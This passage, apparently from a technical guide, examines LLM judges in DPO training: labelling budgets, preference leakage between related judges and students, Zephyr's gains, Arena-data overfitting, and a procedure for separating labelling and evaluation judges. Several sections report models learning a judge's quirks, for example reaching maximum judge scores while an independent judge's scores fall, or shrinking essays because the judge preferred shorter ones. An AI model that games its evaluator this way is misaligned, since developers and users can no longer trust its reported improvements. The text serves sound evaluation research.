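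A probe like Galatolo and Beloucif's is another option when a community can supply only a few hundred labels and no LLM judge reflects its preferences. For four of their five models, training on 50,000 pairs labelled by a probe built from 500 human labels gave better results, as judged by an LLM, than training directly on 1,000 human labels, but worse results than training on 2,500. The probe therefore saves some human labelling but doesn't replace a large human data set.

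### A budget for 50,000 pairs

Dubois and colleagues paid $300 per 1,000 human labels and $12 per 1,000 labels from their main set of simulated annotators. By 2025, Soumik's most accurate set-up cost about $1 per 1,000 comparisons when run with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The price of a human label depends on how carefully annotators read. Dubois and colleagues paid a median of $21 an hour, so 30 cents buys about 51 seconds of an annotator's time. Feng and colleagues' annotators spent 7.3 minutes on an easier comparison. At the $35 an hour that Zheng and colleagues paid, a label that took that long would cost $4.26.

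| Plan | Total with quick labels ($0.30) | Total with careful labels ($4.26) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge labels everything | $50 | $50 |
| Judge labels everything, people relabel 7% | $1,100 | $14,960 |
| People label everything once | $15,000 | $213,000 |

These totals exclude the cost of generating the answers and of checking whether the finished model is better. If 26% of votes are ties, as in MultiPref, getting the 1,050 decisive votes that Lee's rule requires for a 55% win rate takes about 1,425 votes in all, or $430 at the lower price.

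With $3,000 and quick labels, a developer could spend $50 on judge labels for all 50,000 pairs, $300 on having two people label a random 500, and $430 on the final comparison. The remaining $2,220 would buy 7,400 more human labels, enough for 15% of the pairs.

The 500 double-labelled pairs should come first, because they show how to spend the rest of the labelling budget. If the judge's mistakes look random, the rest should go to judge labels. Even with 30% of labels reversed, training with a suitable loss needs only about six times as many pairs as it would with correct labels, and each judge label costs a three-hundredth as much as a human one. If the mistakes cluster in one kind of prompt, as they did with advertising, the money should go to human labels for those prompts.

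## Using the same judge for training data and for evaluation

If the same judge labels the training pairs and scores the trained model, a higher score may partly reflect how well the model has learned that judge's preferences. In an early example, Zephyr's developers used GPT-4's scores from UltraFeedback to label the chosen answers, and GPT-4 then graded the trained model on MT-Bench.

### Zephyr's gain

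Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, then trained it with DPO. GPT-4 judged both of these benchmarks:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| Conversations, then imitating UltraFeedback's top-scored answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| Conversations, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
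| Conversations, then three passes of DPO (final model) | 7.34 | 90.6% |

The final score was higher than the 6.86 of Llama 2 70B Chat, a model ten times larger that Meta had trained on human feedback. Some of the gain may reflect better answers. In one of the paper's examples, a company spends $8,000 on software in its first year and half as much in its second. Before DPO, the model answered $16,000. After DPO, it gave the correct total of $12,000, but then added $2,000 for a third year and still got $12,000. The team picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how often DPO corrected an error.

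A judge's score can rise because quality improved or because the answers now suit that judge better. For judge $J$, write the two parts as

$$\Delta S_J = \Delta q + \Delta t_J$$

A second judge that doesn't share $J$'s taste should measure only $\Delta q$, so subtracting its gain from $J$'s gain estimates $\Delta t_J$. This works best with win rates, since judges differ in how strictly they score. If both judges favor long answers, that shared taste will look like quality. Detecting it requires tasks with answer keys or human raters.

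Tunstall and colleagues reported four benchmarks with answer keys, and Zephyr beat the other 7B chat models on all of them. But they compared it with other developers' models, not with Zephyr before DPO, so the results don't show what DPO contributed. One of the four was TruthfulQA, whose questions are all in UltraFeedback. Tunstall and colleagues call the use of GPT-4 as evaluator the study's main limitation.

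### Measuring preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much a judge favours models trained on data from a related model. They distinguish three relationships between the judge and the model that produced the data:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or training on its outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

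In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The team fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They used base models, which had no earlier chat training that could have given them another model's style. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the fine-tuned models against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

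For judges $A$ and $B$, let $w_A$ be the win rate that $A$ gives its own student, and $\bar w_A$ the average of the win rates that both judges give that student. The leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_A-\bar w_A}{\bar w_A}+\frac{w_B-\bar w_B}{\bar w_B}\right)$$

On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o gave its Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave it 36.8%. Each judge therefore rated its own student higher. The average of the two win rates is 45.95%, so GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above it. By the same calculation, Gemini's figure for its own student is 16.9% above average, and the leakage score, the mean of these two percentages, is 18.4%. When the two students are about equally good and there are no ties, the score is roughly the difference between the judges' win rates in percentage points, which here is 18.3.

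The team later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Averaged over both benchmarks, the scores were:

| Judges, each with its own student | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The near-zero scores don't prove that those judges are unbiased. If Llama rates GPT-4o's style as highly as GPT-4o does, the score will be zero even if both overrate GPT-4o's student. Llama would then be a poor independent check on a model trained with GPT-4o's data, despite coming from another company.

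The direction of the effect is also more certain than its size. Rewording the judge's prompt raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%. For Llama and Gemini with Mistral students, the score is 13.1% in the paper's main results and 7.4% in its significance test.

A closer relationship generally meant a larger bias. The team tested this with GPT and Gemini models and Mistral students:

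| Relationship between data generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation (GPT-4o data, GPT-4 Turbo as judge) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation (GPT-4o data, GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge) | 2.8% |

The second row matters to anyone who uses public data. A Mistral model trained on the judge's answers generated the data for a new Mistral student, and almost all the bias remained after this extra step. The low figure in the last row may be partly due to weaker judges, since erratic verdicts pull every win rate towards 50% and hide a preference.

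### Learning from verdicts instead of answers

These large biases came from supervised fine-tuning, which teaches students to imitate a model's text, but DPO can be done using only the model's preference labels. Li, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on human-written data and sampled two answers from it for each prompt. GPT-4o and Gemini each labelled the pairs, and the team used DPO to train one model on each set of labels. The leakage score averaged 5.2% (7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2), compared with 23.6% for supervised fine-tuning.

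The paper attributes the lower leakage to pairwise training, which earlier research suggests leads to less memorisation. But the data also changed. A student that imitates GPT-4o is trained on thousands of its sentences, while the DPO student received only GPT-4o's choices between answers. DPO on pairs that contain the judge's own answers could therefore produce more leakage than 5.2%. Zephyr's DPO data, UltraFeedback, was of this kind, because GPT-4 wrote some of its answers.

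Even 7.7% matters when a developer is looking for small improvements. If the average of the two judges is the fair result, each judge overstates its own student's win rate by nearly 4 points when the students are evenly matched, so a true win rate of 51% would look like 55%.

Much of the leakage seems to come from style. Judges could barely recognise their own students' answers when asked, but a small classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%. Leakage was smallest on maths questions, which have definite answers and so leave less room for preference.

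Warning the judge against favouritism didn't help. In a test with human labels, the judge's excess errors in favour of related models were 17.8 points without a warning and 18.3 with one. Correcting its verdicts with a bias estimate from similar held-out examples reduced the excess to 7.3 points.

Later work supports the idea that a judge's verdicts alone can pass on its preference, at least in small models. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters write lists of invented words or numbers. They gave a judge a favourite animal, had it score the lists, and trained the models on those scores with reinforcement learning. In 17 of 48 settings, the trained model's own preference moved measurably towards the judge's animal, although the lists never named it. The shifts were tiny, and they detected none with judges from another model family.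 This is some support for keeping model families separate, though the study used reinforcement learning, not DPO.

A small test of leakage with newer models found no consistent effect. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on dental-hygiene coaching examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. If more of this data made a Claude judge more generous, the gap between the scores given by the judges Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol should have widened as the training set grew from 1,000 to 3,800 examples. None of the seven measures showed this in both trained models. But the test would miss a bias already fully present at 1,000 examples, and no expert graded the answers.

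A related judge can also favour a model for reasons unrelated to a training loop. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges in a fixed panel favoured models from their own family. Controlling for how predictable the text was to each judge reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Predictability may also explain part of preference leakage, since a student trained on GPT-4o's answers will tend to write text that GPT-4o can easily predict.

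### Training on Chatbot Arena's data

A benchmark score can also rise because the training data resembles the test prompts. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model with identical settings, changing only the share of training data from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o compared their answers to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B:

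| Share of Arena data | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26.4 points, which the paper reports as a 112% relative gain. Singh and colleagues conclude that access to Arena data can help companies overfit to the leaderboard.

Arena replied that the experiment provides no evidence about scores on Chatbot Arena, because Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an LLM judge and no human votes. This is a fair objection to any claim of a 112% gain on the live site. Arena-Hard's scores correlate highly with human rankings, but that correlation came from comparing existing models, so it doesn't show that people would notice a gain from training one model on similar data.

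The reply also doesn't rule out that people would see a gain. Singh and colleagues have indirect evidence that past data could help on the live site. In their sample of Arena traffic, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

The experiment shows that training on Arena data can more than double a model's win rate on Arena-Hard, as scored by an LLM judge. Arena is right that the effect on human votes remains unmeasured. Whether the gain is overfitting is less clear than the paper suggests. The flat MMLU scores are inconclusive because MMLU mostly tests knowledge. Human votes on open-ended prompts from another source would have been a better test.

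### When the judge's score rises and other measures don't

The clearest example of a training judge's scores diverging from another judge's comes from reinforcement learning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 judges to reproduce scores from gpt-oss-120b, then used the small judges to train chat models. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, most of the chat models eventually received the maximum score of 9 from them. During the same training, gpt-oss-120b's scores for those models peaked and then fell.

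The largest of these judges had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.88 with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set. That didn't prevent the problem, because training pushed the chat models towards answers unlike those in the test. Ordinary DPO on a fixed set of pairs probably exposes fewer of a judge's weaknesses, but repeated rounds of new answers and new labels increase the risk again. LLM judges can give high scores to answers with no useful content, including on Arena-Hard, so agreement between two judges doesn't replace reading the answers.

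In one small DPO study, a model's score from the judge rose while the model got worse on something a program can count. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) tried to make a 0.6-billion-parameter model write Chinese essays with fewer of the stock phrases that make text sound machine-written. GLM-5.3-Flash labelled the training pairs and later judged the trained model. After DPO on 89 pairs, the model won 18 of 24 comparisons with its starting version, lost 2 and tied 4, for a win rate of 83.3%.

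Some of this improvement was real, since the count of repeated phrases fell to zero. But the prompts asked for about 300 characters, and the median essay shrank from 237 characters to 151. With 240 pairs, it fell to 75. The judge had preferred the shorter essay in 68% of the consistently labelled pairs, and the model learned that preference too. Qian rejected the 75-character version because it failed a length check set in advance. Adding a loss term that kept the chosen essays probable brought the median back to 156 characters, with a win rate of 77.1%.

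None of these three studies included a blind human comparison of the trained models. They show that a judge's score can diverge from another judge's score, a knowledge test result or compliance with a length requirement, but not how often DPO raises a judge's score without people seeing any benefit. Qian did ask a person to judge an earlier method, which selected text by its speech rhythm. The automatic measure improved, but the person preferred the selected text in only 8 of 16 pairs. With so few pairs, the comparison could have missed even a fairly strong preference.

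### A procedure for separating the two uses

1. Before labelling, choose judges from different model families for labelling and evaluation. *CoEval* (2026) removes any judge that shares a vendor with the model under test. For a model trained on AI feedback, the rule should also cover the labelling judge and the models that wrote the training answers. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) shows why this is useful. It trained one ranking model directly on a judge's labels and a simpler one to imitate the first. An independent judge scored the simpler model much higher, 0.771 against 0.577, possibly because the first had learned the labelling judge's quirks.

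2. Keep another judge, from a third family if possible, out of the project until the end. Choosing checkpoints with the evaluation judge also fits the model to that judge. Suppose twenty checkpoints are equally good and each measured win rate has an independent standard error of 1.5 points. The best will look about 2.8 points better than it is. The final judge should see new prompts and only the checkpoint already chosen.

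3. Report the score with and without style control, together with the average answer length. Style control covers only the features in its regression, so it won't remove a judge's liking for a certain tone.

4. Run tasks that don't need a judge, such as IFEval, maths problems with answer keys and programs with tests. Set limits for these and for answer length before training, because it is easy to excuse a bad result after seeing a good win rate.

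5. Have people compare the final model with its starting version, without knowing which is which. By Lee's rule, detecting a 60% win rate takes about 263 decisive votes. The voters should resemble the intended users.

If money is short, the checkable tasks and the human comparison should take priority over a third judge, because they are the only steps here that can reveal a preference shared by all the judges.

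### Reading results that conflict

Suppose a developer trains a model with DPO on one judge's labels and compares it with the starting model:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Win rate, labelling judge | 64% |
| Win rate, held-out judge | 57% |
| Win rate, held-out judge with style control | 52% ± 3.5 |
| IFEval | 71% before, 70% after |
| Maths with answer keys | 58% before, 58% after |
| Average answer length | 310 tokens before, 430 after |
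| Win rate, 300 decisive human votes | 54% ± 5.6 |

The 7-point gap between the judges suggests that the model has learned something the labelling judge scores higher than the other judge does. Controlling for style removes another 5 points, probably because the answers are 39% longer. The remaining 2 points are within the margin of error, and the model did not improve on either checkable task.

The interval for the human result runs from about 48% to 60%, which is consistent both with no improvement and with the held-out judge's 57%. Confirming a true win rate of 54% would take about 1,640 decisive votes. It would be cheaper to check whether the labels favour long answers, correct the labels or add a length penalty, and train again. Until then, the developer can say that the model writes longer answers and that two judges prefer them, but not that it follows instructions better.

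If the human win rate were 60%, the interval would exclude 50%. The new model would then be better for these users, even though controlling for style removes almost all of its advantage, because they evidently like the longer answers. But if maths accuracy had also fallen from 58% to 48%, a 60% win rate wouldn't justify using the model for homework help.
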